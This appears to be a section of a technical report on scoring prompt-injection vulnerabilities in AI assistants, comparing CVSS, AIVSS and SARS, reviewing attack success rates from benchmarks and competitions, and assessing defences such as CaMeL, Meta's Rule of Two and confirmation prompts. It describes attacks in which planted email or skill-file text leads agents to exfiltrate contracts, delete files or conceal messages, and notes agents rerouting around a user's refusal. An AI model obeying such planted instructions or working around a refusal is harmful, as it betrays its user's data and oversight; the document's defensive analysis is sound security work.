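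The methods also use different factors. CVSS includes whether a user has to take part. The OWASP method leaves that out but includes the attacker's motive and whether anyone could trace the attack back to him, which CVSS lacks. An attack through the mailbox assistant could rate higher under the OWASP method because the logs would point to the office worker and not to the stranger.

Moia and colleagues call their scores interpretations, not exact measurements. One team used both methods, so the study shows how much scores change with the method, but not how much two teams using the same method would differ. The team preferred CVSS for the rest of its analysis because it found CVSS more objective. CVSS scores still depended on the setting. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 when the model ran on an outside server and 5.0 when it ran on the user's own device, where an attacker would need physical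 access.

### CVSS against a scale for agents

*SkillVetBench* compares CVSS 4.0 with a measure designed for agent skills, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS). A language model reads each skill and rates it from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- how easily outside text can redirect the skill (IFR)
- how sensitive its data is (DG)
- how hard its actions are to undo (AI)
- how far the harm can spread (BR)
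- how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills (CA)

The score is (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7. The weighted sum can reach 27, so dividing by 2.7 gives a score from 0 to 10. The researchers chose the weights by judgement. They gave sensitivity and irreversibility less weight because these often overlap with losses CVSS already counts.

The worked example for SARS, a skill that searches a mailbox and deletes matching messages, is close to the mailbox assistant. The skill gets 3 for redirection, 2 for sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for spread and 2 for combination. The total is 19.5, which gives a score of 7.2, or High. Unlike CVSS, SARS gives a lower score when the harm can be undone. If the user could restore the messages, irreversibility would fall to 1 and the score to 6.1, or Medium.

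The researchers say the two scales measure different dangers, and stress that some skills look harmless under CVSS but dangerous under SARS. Their averages for a set of labelled skills support a weaker conclusion. The table shows the published CVSS averages beside SARS scores calculated from the published averages for the five dimensions.

| Type of problem | Average CVSS 4.0 | SARS |
|---|---|---|
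| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.65 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.34 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.20 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.67 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.19 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.09 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.11 |

CVSS and SARS rank the seven types in almost the same order, with only the bottom two swapped. They differ mainly in the severity scores, which are 2 to 3.3 points higher under SARS for each type. Data exposure, one of the paper's main examples of a danger that CVSS misses, is rated Low under CVSS and Medium under SARS.

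In the public ranking of skills, however, CVSS rated 164 skills High or Critical, while SARS rated 48 that way. A skill can get a high CVSS score for what its code could do to a computer, but a high SARS score requires high ratings on several dimensions together. The average SARS score can therefore exceed the average CVSS score even though fewer skills reach the top SARS levels.

The same language model rated each skill on both scales in a single reading, which probably makes the two ratings agree more than those of independent raters would. The ratings also depended heavily on which model was used. On the labelled set, the share of skills judged vulnerable ranged from 35 percent with one model to 95 percent with another. On the public ranking, the average CVSS score was 0.52 with the most lenient model and 3.35 with the strictest, although the models didn't all rate the same number of skills.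 If a company compared scores from two of these models, the differences would mostly reflect the models rather than the skills.

### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

Raters sometimes differ because one of them doesn't think there is a vulnerability to rate. For example, Moia and colleagues gave several forms of jailbreaking a CVSS score of 7.6, higher than Microsoft's score for the theft of a victim's email through SearchLeak. They recorded a High loss of integrity because a successful attacker can make the model behave as he wishes, and a Low loss of confidentiality because he may see some sensitive data. But on Microsoft's AI scale, an attack that only changes the model's output has no severity.

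Each position follows from what its holders want to protect. If that is the model's behaviour, a jailbreak defeats the protection completely, but if it is other people's data and systems, a jailbreak that gives a user a forbidden answer harms neither. The second view is more useful for deciding what to fix first, because it distinguishes someone misusing their own chatbot from a stranger stealing another person's mail. It works less well when the jailbroken model can also use tools.

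Raters can also disagree about whether a powerful tool's abilities are a feature or a flaw. *SkillVetBench* includes a skill called windows-control, which lets an agent operate a Windows desktop by moving the mouse, typing and taking screenshots. The language model rated it malicious with high confidence. Its stated reason was that the skill is described as offering basic desktop control but can read and change sensitive information in any window. ClawHub, the marketplace that distributes the skill, rated it only suspicious, with medium confidence.

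ClawHub shares some of the concern in its review, which criticises the skill for acting on any visible window without requiring approval or a list of permitted programs. But the review points out that the skill has only the logged-in user's access, adds no background persistence and sends no data over the network. On this view, the skill is a risky tool that somebody could misuse, rather than one built to attack its user.

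The two reviews also disagree about facts. The language model, which read the skill without running it, listed data exfiltration and lasting changes to the agent's memory among its seven findings, while ClawHub found neither exfiltration over the network nor background persistence. A person could settle much of this by reading and running the skill.

Its scores have the same weakness. The skill received 8.0 under SARS and 10.0 under CVSS, and the CVSS vector included a value meaning attackers were already exploiting the flaw. SkillVetBench doesn't run skills or monitor attacks, so the model had no direct evidence for that value. The evidence in the two reviews better supports ClawHub's more cautious verdict.

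### What is a score for once the vendor has fixed the flaw?

CVSS scores mainly help companies decide which updates to install first. For most of the flaws in this section, customers have no update to install. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and fixed the flaws there. In its entry for SearchLeak, Microsoft tells customers that they don't need to do anything and that the CVE exists "to provide further transparency". Its advisory on CoSnitch has the same notice.

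The score also arrives too late to affect how quickly customers protect themselves. According to TechRadar, Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026. Microsoft published the CVE on 18 August. Customers were exposed for about eight months with no public score, and the flaw had already been fixed when the score appeared.

CVSS has no good way to show that a vendor has removed a flaw for everyone. Its optional values for an official fix and unproven exploit code only lower CoSnitch's score from 8.8 to 7.7 and SearchLeak's from 6.5 to 5.7. Those adjusted scores would make more sense for a flaw with a patch that some customers haven't installed.

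Automated databases can add to the confusion. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* includes an estimate, updated in June 2026, that the flaw had about a 0.5 percent chance of being exploited in the next 30 days, although Microsoft had already fixed it. The estimate comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains. EPSS gave CVE-2026-24299, the flaw rated 5.3, a slightly higher chance. The page *CVE-2026-42824* lists one public exploit for SearchLeak on GitHub, but describes it as an archive of technology news digests in Chinese. If a security team's software reads such fields automatically, a news archive listed as an exploit could lead the team to spend time on a flaw that no longer exists.

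The scores can still help customers decide whether to look for signs of past theft. A High rating for confidentiality loss in an assistant connected to the whole company's mail is a good reason to look. Buyers can use the scores to compare how serious a vendor's past flaws were, although Microsoft's revisions and inconsistent labels make that harder. Scores can also help people decide what to connect to an assistant. In CoSnitch, users risked what they had shared with Copilot, and those who had connected Gmail or Google Drive also risked what was stored there.

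The notice that customers don't need to do anything may also be too reassuring in some cases. Varonis warned that instructions planted in Copilot's memory would survive a password change and the end of a session. Fixing the flaw that let an attacker plant them wouldn't necessarily delete them. Microsoft may have cleaned the stored memories as part of its fix, but it hasn't published the details, so a cautious user would check what Copilot has stored. CVSS can record the original change to the memory as an integrity loss, but it has no metric for harm that remains after the fix.

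ChatMate's path traversal is closer to the kind of flaw FIRST designed the scores for. INCIBE lists the affected versions of Azure Kubernetes Service as those before a dated February 2026 release, so administrators can check their version against the record. The Copilot entries have no version that a customer could check.

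## How should an attack that works only sometimes be rated?

The scores so far describe what happens when an attack works. But the mailbox assistant may follow the stranger's instruction one day and ignore it the next, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and the rest of its input has changed. Researchers measure this with the **attack success rate**, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. CVSS can lower the score of an unreliable attack, while AIVSS adds points when an agent's behaviour varies.

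### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually build a simulated workplace, give the agent an ordinary task, plant an instruction in something it will read, and check what it did. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this process in AgentDojo, a widely used test with a simulated office, bank, travel service and team chat. The user might ask for a summary of unread email, while the planted text contains an instruction to send calendar events to an outside server. When the agent stops, an ordinary program checks whether an email went out or money moved. The test also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a direct request from the user, because an agent that can't use the calendar would otherwise appear secure.

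Two tests from 2024 established the method. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used 1,054 cases and found that an agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction 24 percent of the time. *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, was difficult for both attackers and defenders.

Later tests define success in different ways. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a test for web agents called WASP separates partial progress towards the attacker's goal from completing it. For the mailbox assistant, searching for the contracts would be partial progress, and sending them would complete the goal. Counting every agent that starts to obey as a success would make theft look more common than it is.

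### Competitions and skill files

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest recent test of indirect injection, a public competition run with AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, participants had to use text in a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't favour one company's models. The success rate of attacks ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

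In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also hid the attack from the user. If an assistant sent out the contracts and then mentioned it in its reply, the attempt counted as a failure, even though the contracts had already been sent. The published rates therefore understate how often the agents took the harmful action.

Unlike a real stranger, the participants could also see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants, because success rates depend on the attacker as well as the model. When OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of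 scenarios, compared with 13 percent for humans.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The 2026 participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, reports success rates of 27.1 percent for indirect injection and 12.7 percent overall. But that competition had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent, so the published percentages presumably leave out many of the failed attempts. The difference between 27.1 percent and 8.5 percent is therefore weak evidence that models have become three times as safe, because the two rates probably measure different things.

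*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) put harmful instructions in skill files, which agents are supposed to follow. Some were clearly harmful, such as an order to encrypt the user's documents and delete the originals. In single runs, agents carried out these instructions at rates from 8.5 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3 percent (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini), with Gemini 3 Pro at 42.7 percent.

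Other instructions were harmful only in context, such as backing up each edited file to an outside server. Agents followed these in 41 to 79 percent of runs when nobody had told them whether such actions were allowed. These figures are harder to interpret because some users would want the backup. In a fairer test, where agents had received a policy forbidding the action, success rates generally fell, but the attacks still worked.

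Measured success rates depend heavily on the test. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time in the 2026 competition and 15.9 percent of the time in a test that put clearly harmful instructions in skill files. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a third test, by the security company Gray Swan, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time.

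### What the developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in OpenAI's own test, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, which it also uses to train its models, so the result may be less informative about unfamiliar kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that Sol's 3.77 percent failure rate isn't the probability of a breach in real use.

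The second test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded in 8.5 percent of cases against Astra and 27.0 percent against Sol. This result is more informative than the first test's because the attacks came from outside OpenAI, but OpenAI chose to publish it and tested Astra with its safeguards switched on.

Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's attacks. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives a success rate of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The quoted passage lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0 percent within 15 attempts, while OpenAI later reported 27.0 percent. OpenAI drew its attacks from two rounds of the competition, and Anthropic may have used a different selection or different model settings.

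Because of that gap, Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent aren't directly comparable, but both tests included Sol, which allows a rough comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's test, and Astra's was nearly a third of Sol's in OpenAI's, which suggests that Opus 5 is harder to attack with this kind of material. This is weak evidence for choosing between products. Opus 5 also dates from July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November.

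Attack success rates can vary by setting even for one model tested by its own developer. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When it was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded. A buyer who wants an agent to handle web pages and email would learn little from the coding result.

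A success rate of zero in testing doesn't mean that attacks will always fail. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those were a random sample of the situations an attacker could create, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 percent of such situations, at the 95 percent confidence level. They weren't a random sample, so the true rate could be higher, and Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

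### What repetition does

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If attempts are independent and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. At a success rate of 5 percent, an attacker needs 14 attempts to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

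Several published results include rates for both one attempt and many, so the formula can be compared with what happened.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
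| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time, and the error is large after 100 or more attempts. This is probably because a published rate averages easy and hard scenarios. Suppose an attack works half the time in 10 of 100 workplaces and never works in the other 90. The average rate is 5 percent, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts on each workplace would break into 99 percent of them, when they would actually break into only 10 percent.

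An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Schmotz and colleagues found that the position of an instruction within a skill file had a large effect, while changing the user's task had little effect. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the single-run success rate was 42.7 percent, but 61.1 percent of instructions worked in at least one of five positions. The two figures come from different sets of instructions and different judges, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

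An attacker may also be unable to keep trying, because the office worker may notice a dozen strange emails from one address or the vendor may change the model. He can avoid being noticed this way by writing once to each of a thousand people. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, he can expect two successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they aren't, he may get many victims or none, since an email that works on one copy of an assistant may well work on the others.

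### Does a 5 percent success rate make an attack complex?

In CVSS 3.1, Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeated success. It is High if the attacker can't succeed at will and has to put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack. One of FIRST's examples of High is an attacker having to repeat an exploit to win a race condition, a bug that works only when two events happen to occur in the right order.

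That example is close to an email that works one time in twenty, because in both cases the attacker repeats an easy action until it happens to succeed. FIRST rates race conditions as High even though an attacker can often automate the attempts, so the fact that sending twenty emails takes almost no effort doesn't rule out High. If the best available version of an attack succeeds only 5 percent of the time against a given assistant, High is the better choice in version 3.1.

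A 5 percent rate in a published test doesn't establish that, however. It may be an average over agents that always obey the injected instructions in some settings and never in others. FIRST tells raters to assume that the vulnerable software is in whatever configuration the attack requires, so an attack that works reliably in one common setting has Low complexity. The rate may also include failed drafts that an attacker would throw away, like Radware's early emails in the ShadowLeak attack. An attacker can often refine an email on his own account before sending it, so the rater should score the final version.

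Microsoft could reasonably rate EchoLeak's complexity Low, even though Moia and colleagues chose High for most of their 52 threats, because Microsoft was rating one finished attack and the 52 threats are general types of attack.

Changing attack complexity from Low to High would reduce Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5 and NVD's from 7.5 to 5.9. Because complexity has only these two values, the reduction is the same whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

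CVSS 4.0 handles chance under a separate metric, Attack Requirements. FIRST moved race conditions there, and the metric's definition covers attacks that someone may have to launch several times against one target. For the 5 percent email, Attack Requirements would be Present and Attack Complexity could stay Low. A rater might still choose High complexity, reasoning that the model's training against injection is a security measure the attacker has to get around. The choice makes little difference to the score, because CVSS 4.0 puts vectors with Attack Requirements Present, Attack Complexity High, or both in the same, less severe level.

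### Why AIVSS adds points for varying behaviour

AIVSS's non-determinism factor is highest for an agent whose actions vary widely and whose guardrails are weak. The mailbox assistant scored 8.7 with this factor at 1, and would score 8.4 if the factor were 0 and everything else stayed the same.

An assistant that obeyed the stranger's instruction every time would score 8.4, while one that obeyed it once in twenty times would score 8.7. This looks backwards if the score is supposed to reflect the stranger's chances. The CVSS base score might correct this, since AIVSS starts from CVSS 4.0. If the need for repeated attempts lowered the unreliable assistant's base score from 6.9 to 6.0, its final score would be 8.3, just below the reliable one's. The CVSS reduction and the AIVSS increase would nearly cancel out, and a reader of the final score couldn't tell that the stranger's chances had fallen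 by a factor of twenty.

OWASP's factor makes more sense as a measure of how reliable a test is. If an attack works 5 percent of the time, a security team that tries it 20 times has a 36 percent chance of seeing no success, and may wrongly close the report. To be 95 percent confident that a repair has brought the success rate below 1 percent, the team needs about 300 independent attempts without a success. With a predictable agent, one attempt would be enough to tell whether that particular attack still worked.

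This is a valid reason to worry more about an agent whose behaviour varies. It concerns the defender's uncertainty, which more testing can reduce. But the factor stays at 1 even after a thousand tests, unless the agent changes or the rater decides that its guardrails are no longer weak.

### Severity and success rate as two figures

CVSS's approach is more convincing on the attacker's effort and AIVSS's on testing, but under either one, a single score mixes the size of the harm with the chance of causing it. Suppose one flaw lets the stranger steal every contract but works only one time in twenty, and another reliably leaks the lunch rota. With Scope Unchanged and no user interaction, CVSS 3.1 gives them 5.9 and 5.3. Both are Medium, so a company that saw only the scores might treat them alike. If it saw "High loss of confidentiality, 5 percent per attempt", it could work out that a persistent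 attacker might well get the contracts.

The two figures also change at different speeds. The harm depends mainly on what the assistant can access, which stays the same until somebody changes its permissions. The success rate can change with every new model, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A vendor could update the success rate without reassessing how much harm the theft would do.

A success rate is useful only if the vendor also reports the model version, the setting, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and whether the attacker could adapt. The vendor should give rates for several numbers of attempts, since the formula can't reliably calculate the others from the first. It should also count an attack as successful once the data has been sent out, even if the assistant then reports what it did.

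There are good reasons to keep a single score. Security teams sort thousands of flaws by one number, and many would ignore a second. Vendors might also choose tests that their products pass, and the resulting low success rate could make a serious flaw look harmless, much as rating complexity High too readily can now. A sensible compromise is to score the theft as if the attack works, with Low complexity unless the best known version is still unreliable, and to publish the measured success rate beside the score. A company choosing between two flaws with the same score can then first fix the one that attackers can exploit more reliably.

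## Which defences lower the severity, and which only lower the odds?

Training the model and filtering its input lower the odds that the stranger's email works. Removing every way for the assistant to send data out lowers the severity, because even a successful injection can't deliver the office worker's contracts to the stranger. Asking the office worker to approve each message also lowers the CVSS score, but how well this protects the contracts depends on how carefully she reads the request.

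### What each defence changes

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) rates attacks on a healthcare assistant and treats each defence as a change to CVSS properties. It distinguishes defences that keep an attacker from reaching the weak point, those that make it harder to exploit, and those that limit the damage. The table applies the same idea to the mailbox assistant.

| Defence | Effect on the stranger | CVSS 3.1 property | Worst outcome that remains |
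|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads only colleagues' mail | He needs an employee's account | Privileges Required | Theft of the contracts |
| Model training and filters | His email works less often | Attack Complexity, if the attack becomes unreliable | Theft of the contracts |
| Confirmation before sending | The office worker has to approve the message | User Interaction | Theft of the contracts |
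| Access to fewer files | He can obtain less | Confidentiality | Theft of whatever the assistant can still read |
| No outward channel | He receives nothing | Confidentiality | A misleading summary |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls training, warnings in the prompt and filters probabilistic defences, because a skilled attacker can still get past them. A deterministic defence is a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model writes. To keep contracts inside the company, a developer might tell the model never to email them to outsiders, which is a probabilistic defence, or program the agent software to reject outside recipients, which is a deterministic one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) says that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism", so only the software rule guarantees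 that the policy is followed.

Narrower permissions lower the severity only if they block access to the sensitive data. If the company blocks the assistant from the contracts folder but still lets it read the office worker's mailbox, which is full of contracts sent as attachments, the confidentiality loss is still High.

AIVSS's mitigation factor treats defences that lower the severity the same as those that only lower the odds. It reduces the whole score by the same fraction whether the company has installed a good filter or removed the agent's email tool.

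### CVSS's environmental metrics

A vendor's base score is the same for every customer, even one that has removed the email tool. An organisation can re-score a flaw for its own set-up using CVSS's optional **environmental metrics**, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* divides into two groups.

The organisation can use the modified base metrics to replace any of the eight base values. Their abbreviations start with M, so MUI:R means the attack requires user interaction in this organisation's set-up. The organisation uses the security requirements to record how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt it. High means the loss would probably have a catastrophic effect, Medium a serious one and Low a limited one. The formula multiplies the corresponding loss by 1.5, 1 or 0.5 respectively, and by 1 if nobody chooses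 a value.

FIRST wants defences specific to one target, such as a company's own filters, to be counted in these metrics and not in the base score. The base score is calculated as if the system were configured the way the attack needs, so an optional safety setting doesn't affect it, even if most customers turn the setting on. A restriction that the vendor builds in for everyone could lower the base score.

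### The mailbox assistant scored three times

Suppose the company bought the assistant from one supplier and its mail and file services from another, so Scope is Changed. The base vector for the theft is `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N`. The company then considers two changes.

| Set-up | Modified values | Environmental score |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | None | 8.6, High |
| Without an outward channel | `MS:U/MC:N/MI:L` | 5.3, Medium |
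| With confirmation before sending | `MUI:R` | 7.4, High |

NVD also publishes the environmental formula, which is close to the base formula but has slightly different constants when Scope is Changed. The calculation below leaves the security requirements at 1.

1. Combine the losses. A High confidentiality loss alone gives 0.56, both as deployed and with confirmation. Without an outward channel, the only loss is a Low one of integrity, which gives 0.22.
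2. Work out the impact. With Scope Changed, it is 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 × 0.9731 − 0.02)<sup>13</sup> = 3.992. With Scope Unchanged, it is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412.
3. Work out the ease of attack. Without user interaction, it is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. With confirmation, the last number becomes 0.62 and the result is 2.835.
4. Add the two figures, multiply by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, and round up.
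   - As deployed: 1.08 × (3.992 + 3.887) = 8.51, which becomes 8.6.
   - Without an outward channel: 1.412 + 3.887 = 5.299, which becomes 5.3.
   - With confirmation: 1.08 × (3.992 + 2.835) = 7.37, which becomes 7.4.

Removing the outward channel changes three values because it changes which harm is the worst. The stranger can't obtain the contracts, but he can still mislead the office worker with a false summary. That is a Low integrity loss in the assistant itself, so Scope becomes Unchanged. The score is 5.3 only if the company has closed every outward channel. If the chat window still loads pictures from any website, the score goes back to 8.6. It would also be 8.6 if the assistant could delete all the contracts.

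If losing the contracts would be catastrophic, the company sets the confidentiality requirement to High, which widens the gap between the two defences. The assistant then scores 10.0 as deployed and 9.5 with confirmation, but still 5.3 without an outward channel, because the requirement multiplies the confidentiality loss, which is now zero. At the company that is only testing the assistant on internal mail and invented documents, the same flaw scores 5.4, assuming a Low confidentiality requirement and an attacker who needs an employee's account.

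If the company has good evidence that its filter makes the attack unreliable, it can change Attack Complexity to High, which lowers the score to 6.8. This is lower than the score with confirmation, even though the company can still lose every contract to one email that gets through. A lower environmental score doesn't prove that the worst outcome is less severe, so the company has to check which value in the vector changed.

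### Approval by habit

When the assistant asks for confirmation, its CVSS score is 7.4, whether the office worker reads each message carefully or clicks "approve" without looking. If she chooses "always allow", the attack no longer requires any action from her, and the score returns to 8.6.

Many people seem to use approval prompts this way. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study of 16 people who use AI agents. Only 3 said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The group was small and was recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the proportions are rough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what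 the command would do. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often an approval prompt prevents harm.

Repeated approvals aren't good evidence of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work. It also points out that agents look for another route when a user refuses a request. If the office worker refuses to send the contracts by email, the assistant might next ask to put them in a shared folder, and she would have to recognise this as the same theft.

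So confirmation lowers the CVSS severity score but works more like a filter operated by a person. Suppose the stranger's email gets the assistant to propose the theft 5 percent of the time, and the office worker approves nine out of ten such proposals. The success rate falls only from 5 to 4.5 percent, while the score falls by 1.2 points. If she catches nearly all of them, the same 1.2-point reduction understates the protection. User Interaction: Required accurately describes both cases, but a company shouldn't count on the reduction unless confirmation prompts are rare and show the recipient and the attachments.

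Most current products don't meet that standard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Only one design, which adjusts the prompts to the risk of each action, is claimed to reduce fatigue without weakening security. The survey found no product that used it.

The office worker can use her attention better by setting a rule once. Participants in the *Options, Not Clicks* study wrote rules such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses", and they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with the researchers' system as with ordinary prompts. If software enforces such a rule, the contracts can't go to the stranger even when she is tired, so the rule lowers the confidentiality loss as well as the odds.

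### How CaMeL separates control from data

All these defences leave one model both reading the stranger's email and choosing the next tool call. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the two jobs between two models. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, and Kolluri and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The planner, a model with authority to choose actions, reads the user's request but no emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program that calls the necessary tools.
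2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables. The planner can refer to a variable by name but never sees what it contains.
3. When the program needs someone to understand a text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined reader. This second model can summarise the text or extract an address from it, but it can't call tools or change the program.
4. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the tool's rules.

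If the office worker asks for a summary of her new mail, the planner writes a program that fetches the mail, gives it to the reader and displays the result. The stranger's instruction reaches only the reader. It can distort the summary, but it can't add a search for contracts, because the program is already complete and contains no such step. The assistant still has its email tool for when she asks it to send something, but the stranger can't use it.

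The rules on data flow matter when the program does send something. She might ask the assistant to email the latest contract to the address in a customer's message, and the stranger might have forged that message. The program would then carry out the plan she wanted but send the contract to his address. The record attached to the contract prevents the theft if it lists who may read the contract and he isn't among them.

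Such records also have to survive when a model combines documents. In the version that Kolluri and colleagues use, text derived from two documents may go only to people who can read both. If A, B and C may read the first and B, C and D the second, then:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Text is also untrusted if any part of its source was untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues then need only two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action if untrusted data didn't influence the decision or the details that matter. It may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it. The contract theft breaks both rules, because the stranger's email prompted it and the stranger isn't allowed to read the contracts.

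CaMeL still does not stop some attacks. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account number. When the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the agent sends the money to the attacker without following any planted instruction. CaMeL can require account numbers to come from a trusted source, but somebody has to write that rule for the payment tool, and the protection depends on how well they write it. The planner also reads the descriptions of the installed tools, so a malicious description could influence it.

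Defences also can't stop the leaks that a task itself requires. If the assistant answers a stranger's meeting request, the answer reveals whether the office worker is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) allows for this by comparing the agent with a reference agent that carries out the same task. The paper defines an agent as secure if an injection reveals no more than the attacker could learn from the reference agent.

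### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who doesn't want to rebuild an agent this way can restrict what it does in one session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent can have: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change something or communicate externally. Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

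Meta adapted the rule partly from Willison's three conditions for data theft. Meta widened the last condition, so the rule also covers an assistant that can delete files but not send anything.

Meta suggests several ways for an email assistant like the office worker's to comply. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, or work without sensitive data. It could also read mail from anyone and use sensitive data, but send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

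Those last two restrictions aren't equally strong, though Meta treats them as equivalent. If software limits the recipients to the office worker's colleagues, the stranger can't get the contracts but could still have false messages sent in her name, so the attack would score 5.8. Checking the draft is the same confirmation step that scored 7.4, and Meta warns that the rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. A company that follows the Rule of Two should record which restriction it chose, because "two of three" can describe either.

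The rule doesn't cover false information in the assistant's reply, which Meta calls a lower-consequence outcome. Microsoft draws a similar line in its severity table, and the false bank account number is a problem for both.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that closes channels through which data could leave. It limits or switches off live web access, pictures in replies, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services, and file downloads, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT can still browse stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. With these limits, Deep Research could not have sent private data to an attacker's server, as it did in the ShadowLeak attack.

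OpenAI calls ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode deterministic because it disables certain features and doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. In CVSS terms, it reduces the confidentiality loss, but ChatGPT might still follow a planted instruction and give a false answer. OpenAI states in its documentation, quoted in CyberSensus' *OpenAI Closes the Exits*, that the mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but doesn't guarantee that it will prevent it. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, Check Point researchers found a flaw that let them bypass Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

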